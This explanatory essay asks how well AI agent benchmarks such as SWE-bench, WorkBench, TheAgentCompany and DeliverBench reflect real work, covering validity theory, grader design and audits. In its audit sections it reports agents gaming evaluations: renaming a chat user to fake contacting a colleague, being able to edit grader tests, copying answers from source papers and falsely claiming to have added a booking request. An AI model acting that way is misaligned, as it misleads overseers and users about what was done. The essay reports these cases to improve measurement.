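# Do AI agent benchmarks measure real-world task performance?

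## What an agent benchmark scores and what validity means

An AI agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as running code or operating a browser, to complete a task. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks plus a rule for scoring what the agent returns or changes. Developers use the scores to decide what to train next, and the European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, as Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues point out in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025). Whether the scores are good enough for these uses depends on how much they reveal about the work an agent would do outside the test.

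*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines a task as a single test with set inputs and set criteria for success. The grader decides the score. It can be code, such as a unit test (a short program that runs part of some software and checks the result), an AI model with a rubric (a written list of criteria), or a human expert. Code graders are cheap and consistent, but they reject good answers that their programmers did not foresee. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5, working on a flight-booking task, found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and the grader marked this as a failure. Model graders handle open-ended work better, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need checking against people's. Experts give the most trusted verdicts but are slow and expensive.

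Some graders check the end state, which is the condition of the computer, database or website after the agent stops. For example, if an agent reports that it has booked a flight, the grader checks the database for a reservation. Benchmarks for computer-use agents, which work through on-screen windows, menus and buttons, usually take this approach. Other graders score a deliverable, which is a finished product for a person to use, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a code change.

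A benchmark score reflects both the model and its scaffold, the software that gives the model the tools, memory and instructions it needs during a task. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of the tasks in one coding benchmark with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. The main SWE-bench leaderboard mixes many kinds of system, so the SWE-bench team keeps a separate "Bash Only" view for comparing models.

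Scores also depend on chance, because the same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If an agent succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in three tries about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³) and in all three only about 42% of the time (0.75³). Both figures are legitimate to report. A programmer who can discard bad attempts may care about the first, while a company whose agent deals with customers should care about the second.

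### One task from start to score

SWE-bench is the usual example of an agent benchmark for software. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. Users report bugs or request features in "issues", contributors propose changes in "pull requests", and each project's maintainers merge the changes they accept. The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests with and without the contributor's fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The benchmark is appealing because the problems and code are real, and the contributors wrote the tests for their own projects, with no benchmark in mind.

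Some SWE-bench tasks were unfair or nearly impossible, so OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 for vagueness in the issue text and for tests that would reject valid solutions, and OpenAI used the worst of the three ratings. This rule and a check for other major problems removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified.

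One of the 500 tasks comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The issue describes a crash in kernS, a function that turns typed text into a mathematical expression, when the input is (2\*x)/(x-1). It includes the code that triggers the crash and the error message, which shows that the function used a variable before giving it a value. The agent receives this text and a full copy of SymPy as it stood just before the human fix, but not the tests. Across the SymPy tasks in SWE-bench, the library averages nearly 1,700 files and 678,000 lines of code. The agent has to find the function, work out what went wrong and edit the code. Its edits become a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add.

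A program scores the agent's patch. It takes a clean copy of the repository, installs it, adds the contributor's tests, applies the patch and runs the test files that the contributor had changed. It then compares the results with two lists. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human fix and passed after it. For this task, the contributor had added a line checking that kernS returns the right expression for the input in the issue. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human fix, and they catch patches that repair one thing and break another. A task counts as resolved only if every test on both lists passes, so a patch that fixes the crash but breaks one older test gets no credit. A patch that the program cannot apply also gets no credit. The median task in the original SWE-bench has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. An agent's score is the percentage of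 tasks it resolves.

Researchers still use this procedure, with some added safeguards. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026), which compares debugging tools for agents, restored the test files before grading so that an agent could not pass by editing the tests. It also removed project history that might have revealed the human fix.

The grader checks only how the patched code behaves under those test files. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that the files may not cover everything a patch can affect. Jimenez and colleagues themselves warned that passing tests is not enough, since models often write code that is less thorough or less readable than a person's. Maintainers might also reject a patch that passes. These reservations matter more as more patches pass. In 2023 the best model resolved 1.96% of the original tasks, whereas Anthropic reports that scores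 on SWE-bench Verified have since risen from 40% to more than 80% in a single year.

### Kinds of validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they wanted to test things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They call a good test valid, and they distinguish several kinds of validity.

Suppose a supermarket hires cashiers by timing how fast each applicant scans the same fifty items. The test is fair, ranks applicants consistently, and measures a useful skill, but it leaves out other parts of the job, such as asking a teenager for proof of age or sorting out a declined card. The applicants also know they are being timed. Work psychologists distinguish what people can do from what they will do on an ordinary day. Klehe and Anderson's *Working Hard and Working Smart* reports an experiment with 138 people in which motivation rose significantly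 under conditions meant to bring out maximum performance. The supermarket may therefore rank applicants accurately by scanning speed and still not hire the best cashiers.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The scanning test has high construct validity as a test of scanning, but much less as a test of being a good cashier. Content validity is how well the test items cover the important parts of the ability or job. Criterion validity is how well the score agrees with an outside measure of success, such as the cashier's error rate six months later. Ecological validity is how closely the test resembles the real setting, and it is low for a scanning test timed in a silent room. Scholars disagree about whether the other kinds are all aspects of construct validity or separate from it, but the distinction makes little practical difference.

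Validity depends on the claim someone makes from a score. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that does well on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. From the same score, one person might conclude that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and another that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The second conclusion goes much further beyond the evidence than the first, so it needs much more support.

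A SWE-bench Verified score supports narrow claims about a model's ability better than broad ones. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) found that nearly half the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and that 87% are bug fixes. The developers who screened the tasks judged that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. They judged that only three tasks would take more than four hours. The fixes are also small. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports an average of two functions and 14 lines, compared with nine functions and 146 lines for the Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with larger tasks. Brand and Denain conclude that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium issues in Python projects by itself. That seems right,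 but it would be much weaker evidence that the model can do a software engineer's job.

The problem with that last step is construct underrepresentation, which means that the test doesn't cover important parts of the ability or job it stands for. SWE-bench Verified has no system design tasks and few that involve new features or vague requests. Its developers removed tasks with unclear descriptions because it is unfair to mark an agent down for guessing wrong. But working out what a colleague meant is a large part of many programmers' week, so removing those tasks also made the test less like the job.

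Construct-irrelevant variance is the opposite fault, in which scores differ because of something other than the ability being tested, such as formatting habits. The early SWE-bench results may contain an example. In the main 2023 experiment, the scoring program could apply a patch from Claude 2 for only 43% of tasks, so more than half of that model's zeros came before any test could run. Programmers rarely write patch files by hand, and getting the line counts wrong would be a poor reason to call someone a bad programmer. But formatting did not explain all the failures. When Jimenez and colleagues let Claude 2 rewrite entire files instead, its score fell from 4.8% to 2.2% in a setting where it was given the files to edit. Irrelevant variance can also raise a score. The issues and their fixes are public, and half of them date from 2020 or earlier, so a model's training data may have included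 the answers.

### How well benchmarks are validated

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how often developers of language model benchmarks address validity. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, mostly from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, then screened out off-topic articles, leaving 522. After reading those, 29 expert reviewers kept 445. For each article, a reviewer completed a questionnaire on what the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored them and what its creators claimed from the results.

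Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they measured, although about half of the definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, so readers of the other 84% cannot easily tell real differences from noise. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

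The result most relevant to agents is in the appendix, where reviewers recorded whether benchmark builders had compared their results with results from a more realistic setting, for example by checking a model's medical exam score against how much it helps doctors in practice. The builders had done so in 23 cases and had not in 308. In another 119, the reviewer judged the benchmark itself to be realistic. Such comparisons measure criterion validity, and these counts suggest that benchmark builders rarely make them.

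These numbers are less precise than their decimal points suggest. One reviewer coded most of the articles alone, and where two reviewers coded the same article, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, correcting a few miscoded articles would not turn 23 into a majority. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, and many of the benchmarks it includes are question-and-answer tests without an agent.

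Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark builders should define what they measure, keep other skills out of the score, choose tasks that represent the whole range, acknowledge the limits of reused data, check whether models have already seen the questions, use statistics, study the errors, and explain why the score supports their claim. Keeping other skills out of the score matters most for agents. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 21.1% required answers in a structured data format such as JSON, which some models find hard to produce. They suggest testing formatting separately and allowing retries, so that formatting errors are not mistaken for a lack of the ability being tested.

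### The output and the job

A software project can use a SWE-bench patch directly, and if the patch works, merging it fixes the bug. A lot of office work instead produces intermediate outputs, which are steps toward a result. For example, an analyst might turn a company's invoice database into a weekly table of late payers, which a colleague uses to send reminders. A benchmark based on the analyst's work would probably score the table, including its layout. But an agent with access to the database and the company's email could send the reminders itself, so nobody would need the table.

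A low score for laying out the table badly may reflect a skill that no longer matters for that agent, and even a high score doesn't show whether it would send the right reminder to the right customer. The layout does still matter if a manager wants to check the table before anything goes out. The general question is how much anyone can infer from a score on a handed-in output about an agent that could act on the raw inputs. These are the files, databases, messages and systems a job starts from, before anyone has summarised or organised them. The answer depends largely on whether the output was really part of the job.

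## Whether a formatted or intermediate output is part of the job

Many office documents exist because of human limits. A weekly table of late payers, for instance, saves a colleague from reading thousands of invoice records. It needs clear headings because the colleague has never seen those records.

When one agent does the whole job, a benchmark that scores the headings tests a human convention. The agent could lose marks for not following the headings even if it treats every customer correctly. Agents do skip steps people set out for them. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which tested coding agents on neuroscience datasets, reports that they often bypassed the ready-made data-access tools and processed the raw data directly.

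Companies dropped unnecessary paperwork long before AI agents existed. After Ford took a stake in Mazda, Ford's managers noticed that their company had 500 accounts payable clerks and Mazda only a handful. According to the magazine strategy+business, the only difference was Ford's invoice process, and dropping it let Ford cut three-quarters of those jobs. Martin explains that the staff who received the goods now processed the information about them instead of sending it to accounts payable. Drawing on cases like this, the management writer Michael Hammer (1990) argued in *Reengineering Work* that automating existing processes had not brought companies the dramatic improvements they needed. A skills test for Ford's clerks might have measured very accurately how well they processed invoices, even though most of that processing turned out to be unnecessary.

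Some benchmarks give a lot of weight to presentation. *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data analysis agents, includes a prompt for an AI judge to compare two reports on readability and depth of analysis, scoring each criterion from -10 to 10. Up to four readability points in either direction depend on how quickly a reader can grasp the main ideas, and the prompt suggests bold and italic type as ways to help. A report can lose as much for being hard to read as for being shallow. This weighting is reasonable if an executive will read the report, but hard to justify if another program will process it.

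Rubrics can also introduce human conventions. *FinProBench* (2026), which compares financial documents by agents and professionals, notes that if a rubric is derived from a professional's document, a win for that document is "close to tautological". It therefore adds a second rubric based on other documents of the same type. Under that rubric, the human document won 8 of 20 tasks, Claude Code won 7, Codex 3 and Qoder 2, although 20 tasks are too few to separate them reliably. People led on structure, accuracy, compliance and presentation, while Qoder led on depth of analysis and disclosure of risks. The second rubric is fairer, but it can still reflect human conventions because it comes from documents that people wrote for human readers.

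### Why people still need many of these documents

The document is often what the client is paying for, as with a contract, so an agent that handles the underlying data well still has to produce the document.

Someone also has to take responsibility for the work. A finance manager who approves 100 payment reminders needs to see what each customer owes. If the layout hides the doubtful cases, the manager will probably miss some, so good presentation can be part of doing the job well.

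Written records help people catch mistakes too. A salesperson who sees the table of late payers might spot a customer who paid yesterday, but nobody can do that if the agent goes straight from the database to the email system. An agent might also send the right reminder but close the customer's account by mistake, then write a report that mentions only the reminder.

A report can also claim work that the agent didn't do. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a travel agent that tells a customer it has added a request for a quiet room, although the request field in the booking is still empty. A grader that reads only the conversation could pass this run. Scoring reports is reasonable, but the case for it is weak if the grader doesn't also check what the agent did.

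One way to tell whether an output is necessary or just conventional is to ask whether anyone would lose anything without it. Ford lost little when it dropped its invoice process, but a client who never receives the contract they asked for loses the whole product. For the table of late payers, the answer depends on whether a manager checks it before the reminders go out.

"Anyone" has to include people who might need the output later. A payment record may go unopened for years until a customer disputes a bill. It is also better to ask the question about each scored feature than about the whole document. If a manager needs the amounts in a table but doesn't care about its bold headings, a benchmark should score the amounts but not the headings.

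### An invented example with 100 invoices

Suppose two agents each handle the same 100 cases of unpaid invoices. In each case the agent has to take the right action, such as sending a reminder or leaving alone a customer who has already paid, and then write a report. One grader checks the action. Another sees only the report and decides whether it is clear and complete enough to be acceptable. These numbers are made up:

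| | Right action | Acceptable report |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90 | 60 |
| Agent B | 70 | 85 |

Agent A leads by 20 cases on actions, and agent B leads by 25 on reports. The action score measures how often customers would get the right treatment if the agent worked alone, and the report score how often a manager would get a usable document.

Averaging the two scores doesn't settle which agent is better, because the result depends on the weights. With equal weights, B wins 77.5 to 75. If actions count for more than five-ninths of the total (about 56%), A wins.

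B wrote 85 acceptable reports but took only 70 right actions, so at least 15 of its acceptable reports accompany a wrong action. A manager who reads only the reports might approve all 15. A explained at least 30 of its right actions badly. If the company needs both a right action and an acceptable report, A succeeds in between 50 and 60 cases and B in between 55 and 70. The company would need the results for each case to find out which does better.

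### Answers, end states and workflows

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents for office and professional work, sorts benchmarks by whether passing a task depends on an answer, a deliverable, the end state or the whole workflow.

*CRMArena* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2024) scores agents' answers to 1,170 questions across nine kinds of customer service task. The questions use data for a fictional shoe company, stored in a real Salesforce system. Salesforce is customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep track of customers, orders and complaints. In one kind of task, the agent reads a new complaint, works out which employee should handle it and returns that employee's ID, which the grader compares with the correct one. The agent never assigns the complaint to anyone, so its answer is an intermediate output that another person or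 program would have to act on.

This kind of grading takes little effort, and it can ignore style. In *CRMArena-Pro*, the follow-up benchmark by Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025), a program extracts the ID from a longer reply before checking it. But as Xu and colleagues note, a correct answer does not show that the agent's database queries were correct. CRMArena also doesn't list the records behind each answer, so *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses its data and asks agents to cite their evidence, had to reconstruct them. Agents should also refuse some requests even when they can answer correctly. CRMArena-Pro includes requests for confidential information, which the models tested in 2025 almost never refused without special instructions.

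*WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office with five databases for email, calendar, customers, projects and website traffic. A task might ask the agent to cancel the next meeting with Carlos. When the agent stops, a program scores the end state by comparing all five databases with the expected result, so the agent can take any route and correct mistakes along the way. The program counts a side effect if the agent leaves behind a change that doesn't match the expected result, such as an email to the wrong person, but not if it fails without changing anything.

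In 2024 the best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 43% of WorkBench's 690 tasks and caused side effects in 26%. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% and caused side effects in 1.9%. Part of the improvement comes from fixes to the benchmark, which alone raised GPT-4's score from 49% to 57% in a like-for-like comparison. The tasks have also been public since 2024, so they may be in newer models' training data.

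In Styles and Miller's results, Claude Fable 5 failed about 16 tasks, and about 13 of those failures left a harmful change behind. GPT-4 failed far more often and was much more likely to do harm on any given task, but fewer than half of its failures were harmful. These results appear to contradict Styles and Miller's conclusion that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways.

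Comparing databases works only when a task has one correct outcome, and it cannot grade a question whose answer leaves the databases unchanged. In the original benchmark, 18% of tasks required no change, so an agent that did nothing would have passed them. Conventions can also affect the grade. In 56 tasks, the old grader could fail a correct chart because its filename had a different end date. The 2026 version accepts either date.

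*Salesforce Koa* (2026) describes a newer Salesforce benchmark, CRMAgentBench, in which agents change a mock database. The grader checks those changes as well as the final message. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each completed 91% of the 97 tasks.

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) scores an agent's workflow in a simulated software company with its own websites and chat system, where AI models play the agent's colleagues. Each of the 175 tasks has checkpoints worth a set number of points. A checkpoint may require an action, a correct piece of data or a conversation with the right colleague. Programs grade most checkpoints by inspecting files, websites and sometimes the agent's browsing history, and an AI model judges the rest.

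Half of the score for a task depends on the share of points the agent earns, and the other half depends on finishing everything:

score = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × F

F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that earns three of four points scores 37.5%, and earning the fourth raises its score to 100%. In the original experiments, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of tasks and had an average score of 39.3%, which means it earned about 26% of the available points on the tasks it did not finish.

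Partial credit shows how far an agent got, but an employer may have little use for the unfinished work. In one task, the agent must copy a code repository, build the program and start a server. If the server never starts, the copied code is of little use. A checkpoint can also penalise an agent that reaches the result in a different way. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, reduces this problem by scoring its checkpoints (about 27 per task) against the final state and in any order.

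Checking the steps an agent took is still useful. One agent in TheAgentCompany couldn't find the person it needed in the chat system, so it renamed another user to match. A grader that checked only for a message to someone with that name would have passed the agent.

### DeliverBench and work that builds on itself

An agent may later use its own documents as inputs, and then their quality matters even if no person reads them. In *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark around this. They worked with 13 professionals, including lawyers and investment bankers, to reconstruct 11 real projects. Four are in finance, two are in medicine, and the others cover design, data operations, strategy, audit and law. The projects have 6 to 21 subtasks each, 150 in total, and each project ends with a package of files for the client.

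In one project, the agent helps a company refinance its debt. The agent first reports on the company's earnings, permits, equipment and taxes. It then uses those reports to write a presentation for lenders and propose terms, puts the terms into a financial model, answers the lenders' questions and prepares documents for signing. The simulated lenders respond to the agent's own presentation. The benchmark never replaces an agent's faulty file with a correct one, so an early mistake can reach the signing documents unless the agent catches it. Agents also have to revise their work as they go, because 64% of the benchmark's 661 input files arrive after a project has begun.

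DeliverBench gives each agent two scores out of 100. The process score is the average across subtasks, with each submission judged by the information available at the time. The final score covers the finished package, including the quality of each file, whether the files agree and whether the package meets the client's requirements. An AI judge checks the submissions against expert-reviewed criteria (4,313 in total), and a program adds up the weighted results. Certain fatal errors reduce the final score to zero.

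Liu and colleagues ran seven systems, each a model with its scaffold, once on every project. The last column shows how many final packages scored at least 75.

| Model | Process score | Final score | Packages at 75 or above (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.8 | 65.0 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7 | 63.7 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 73.2 | 60.4 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.7 | 59.4 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.9 | 58.2 | 0 |
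| GLM 5.2 | 63.0 | 44.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.1 | 40.4 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5 scored at least 90 on half of the subtasks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 36%, and no other system on more than 26.7%. Claude averaged 10.5 hours per project and GPT about two.

Final scores were lower than process scores for every system and in 69 of the 77 individual runs. The two scores use different criteria, so the gap may mean that the final test is harder rather than that the work got worse as the projects went on. Disagreements between files don't seem to be the main cause, because system averages were higher for agreement between files (50.9 to 73.0) than for the quality of individual files (38.1 to 65.7).

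The ranking is also less certain than it looks in the table. Kimi K3 scored zero on the refinancing project because of a fatal error, while the other systems scored between 28 and 42. A typical score on that project would have put it almost level with GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The AI judge agreed with human experts on 93.3% of 478 decisions, but all of them concerned GPT-5.6 Sol's work on three projects.

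The individual failures are more informative than the averages. In a due diligence project, new information reduced a payment from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. GLM 5.2 recorded the correct amount in a note about its changes but left the old amount in the table used for the calculations. Anyone who read only the note would have thought the problem was fixed. In the audit project, all seven systems responded to the reviewers' comments, but only four carried the corrections through to the other affected files.

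Some intermediate outputs are a necessary part of the job. During a forensic investigation, Claude Opus 5 failed to submit a workbook of reconciled transactions and scored zero on that subtask. In the next subtask, it noticed that the file was missing and rebuilt it, with 3,327 rows, because later parts of the analysis referred to it. It went on to get the highest final score on the project, 84.1. The benchmark was right to score the workbook because it was the source for the later analysis.

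Liu and colleagues used similar reasoning when they designed the benchmark, basing the criteria for each file partly on what later subtasks would need from it. They also score how easily the recipient can use the files, which makes sense when a client is paying for them. On average the systems scored 75.8 for completeness, meaning they included what the client asked for, but only 54.4 for usability.

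### Predicting usefulness and finding the limits of ability

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a test needs different evidence to support different claims. The choice of what to score also depends on the claim. A company considering an agent wants to forecast how useful it will be, while a safety researcher may want to find the limits of what a model can do, such as whether it could carry out a harmful task.

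A test used to forecast job performance should match the workplace as closely as possible. The agent should have the same files, permissions and reviewers as on the job, and usually one attempt. If employees would have to rewrite the agent's reports, its score should be lower, even if it understood the data perfectly. The more harmful mistake here is to overestimate the agent and give it work it can't handle.

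When a test is meant to bound a model's ability, the serious mistake is to underestimate that ability. The tester should give the model the raw inputs, good tools and many attempts, and should not fail it over a badly formatted table. Even then, the result is only a lower bound, because a model that fails might succeed with a better scaffold. To claim an upper bound, the tester needs separate reasons to think that more attempts and better tools wouldn't help.

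Microsoft's results show how much the number of attempts matters. Its benchmark grades 507 business tasks, mainly by the records the agent leaves behind, and each model tried every task 20 times. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.4% of its attempts. It solved 91.1% of the tasks at least once, but only 25.2% in all 20 attempts.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 had almost the same average, at 37.9% and 37.7%. Kimi solved more tasks at least once (84.2% against 70.0%), while Claude solved more tasks every time (13.8% against 3.2%). Kimi therefore has the stronger result for estimating the limit of a model's ability, and Claude has the stronger result for predicting steady daily work.

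One set of runs can serve both purposes if the benchmark reports its measurements separately. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026, not Salesforce's similarly named benchmark) gives separate results for the outcome, the agent's route, its speed and cost, and its compliance with company policy. *DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed checklists for requirements that a program can verify and an AI judge for meaning and presentation. For the invoice agents, a researcher who wants to know what they can do would start with A's 90 right actions and ignore its 60 acceptable reports. A company whose manager approves every case would need to know how often each agent got both the action and the report right.

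## Audits of tasks and graders

A benchmark that tests the right thing can still score it badly, because some tasks may be impossible or the grader may pass poor work and fail good work. Researchers look for these faults by reading the tasks, running the graders on work of known quality, and reviewing recordings of agents' attempts.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for treating a score as evidence of ability. The first is task validity, which means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task's designers want to test. A task that nobody can solve fails this condition, and so does a task that an agent can solve by a shortcut. The second is outcome validity, which means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed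 the task. A grader that rejects correct results or accepts wrong ones fails this condition.

Zhu and colleagues turned these conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. For task validity, an auditor checks, for example, whether the environment resets between tasks, whether the agent can access the answers, and whether a reference solution passes. The checks for outcome validity depend on the type of grader. A grader that searches for the right words in a reply should reject a reply that lists every possible answer. A grader that compares databases should allow every acceptable end state and detect unrequested changes.

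They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena (tasks on websites) and tau-bench (customer service for an airline and a shop). Seven had faults in task validity and seven had faults in outcome validity, so at least four had both. All ten had gaps in their reporting, and for eight the reporting did not acknowledge the benchmark's weaknesses.

The fault in tau-bench lets an agent pass some tasks by doing nothing. In these tasks, customers ask for things that the company's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, so the grader counts the task as a success if the database is unchanged. These tasks make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks, and an agent that does nothing passes all of them. It therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

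An agent that reads the rules and refuses an impossible request deserves to pass, so airline scores aren't necessarily all 38 points too high. But the score doesn't distinguish that agent from one that gave up. If an agent passes 60 of 100 such tasks, an airline would want to know whether it passed all 38 impossible requests by doing nothing and fulfilled only 22 of the 62 possible ones, or fulfilled 60 of the 62 and mishandled every impossible one.

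Zhu and colleagues measured the effects of several other faults. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write code for graphics chips, ran each program on random numbers but always in arrays of the same shape. This overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Loose text matching and an unchecked AI judge inflated WebArena scores by 1.4% to 5.2%. Some faults lower scores. In the browser tasks of OSWorld, a benchmark for computer-use agents, changes to live websites reduced one agent's score by 28 points.

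In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, agents could alter the grader's tests, so an agent could have scored 100% without solving anything. An auditor can only tell whether any agent on the leaderboard exploited this flaw by examining what the agents did.

Faults can be simple to fix once someone finds them. In CVE-Bench, a security benchmark, the grader for one type of attack checked whether a certain command appeared in the database's log, but not whether the database had run it. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated performance by 32.5%.

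### Tests written for one particular fix

SWE-bench grades an agent's patch with tests that a human contributor wrote for their own fix. OpenAI removed many unfair tasks when it made SWE-bench Verified, and it reviewed the benchmark again in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). This review covers 138 of the 500 tasks, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported.

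An audit of 138 tasks found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details of the code that the issue didn't specify. In 26, they checked for features that weren't part of the issue. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

One of the 49 comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user had asked for its diagrams to show the types of variables. The contributor's fix added a helper function called get_annotation, and the accompanying tests import that function by name. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails, because the test file can't load. The contributor had no reason to avoid this, since the tests only had to show that one change worked and nobody expected them to be used to grade other solutions.

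One of the 26 comes from SymPy, the algebra library. A contributor fixed three issues in a single merged change and wrote tests for all three. The benchmark gives the agent only one. Agents often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

A programmer on either project could have asked the maintainers what they wanted, or renamed a function in a minute, so failing these tasks is poor evidence that an agent would fail at the job.

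The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for a strong model, and the rate across the whole benchmark is probably much lower. But even if the 362 unaudited tasks are all sound, the 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no agent could pass any of the flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only 2.7 points above the best score when OpenAI published its audit (80.9%).

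Some models pass tasks that look impossible, possibly because they remember the answers from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one, the tests required a parameter that the issue didn't call for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task over 15 turns. In some cases, all three reproduced the human fix or exact details of the task text. This shows that the models had seen some of the answers in training, but not how much that raised their scores. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

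In eight months, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's subsequent audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Both reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so they would have missed any fault that the filter missed.

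The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI agents. Weak tests let incomplete fixes pass, so broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. The best model passed 587 tasks (80.3%). If the engineers were right, only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. With the lower count of 200 broken tasks, the minimum is 56. Some of those passes may be incomplete fixes, and in others the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. Subtracting the broken tasks is therefore not enough to correct the score.

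Weak tests can also change leaderboard rankings. Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues, who found that wrong patches could pass the tests for 5.2% of tasks in SWE-bench Verified. As a result, 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were incorrect.

### Checking recorded attempts

Besides auditing tasks for potential problems, researchers can review recordings of agents' attempts to see what actually went wrong. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models reviewed every recording. They disagreed on 74, either about the verdict or about why the agent had failed, so two groups of people reviewed those 74, along with 30 others.

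Dong and colleagues concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 cases, the grader failed an agent that had succeeded, such as a WebArena agent that correctly listed the five posts recommending a single book. The other seven wrong verdicts were on impossible tasks, for example because a search engine required proof that the user was human. The error rate varied widely between benchmarks. Five of 23 verdicts were wrong for WebArena, but none of 24 were wrong for WorkArena, which checks records in business software.

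Graders had wrongly rejected the agent's work in 10.7% of the failures examined here. At that rate, an agent that fails 60 tasks out of 100 should have passed about six of them. Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so they could not find cases where a grader passed work that it should have failed.

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for that error in 2,385 recordings from 15 benchmarks, to find out how often agents scored well by a route that didn't need the ability being tested. An agent might use a published answer, a file it wasn't supposed to see, a predictable pattern in how the benchmark generates its tasks, feedback that gives away the target, or a mistake in the scoring program.

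An AI judge examined suspicious moments in each recording. It counted a case only if the benchmark left a shortcut open, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. Opening a hidden file without using it did not count. The only exception was a fault in the scoring program itself, such as giving full marks to an empty submission, which counted even if the agent had done nothing.

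To test this detector, Shao and colleagues labelled 53 recordings from the Frontier Science benchmark by hand. In 38 of them, the agent had copied its answer from the source paper. The detector flagged 29 of those 38 (a recall of 0.76) and two clean recordings, for a precision of 0.94. It agreed with all 21 labels on a second benchmark. Its accuracy on the other 13 benchmarks is unknown.

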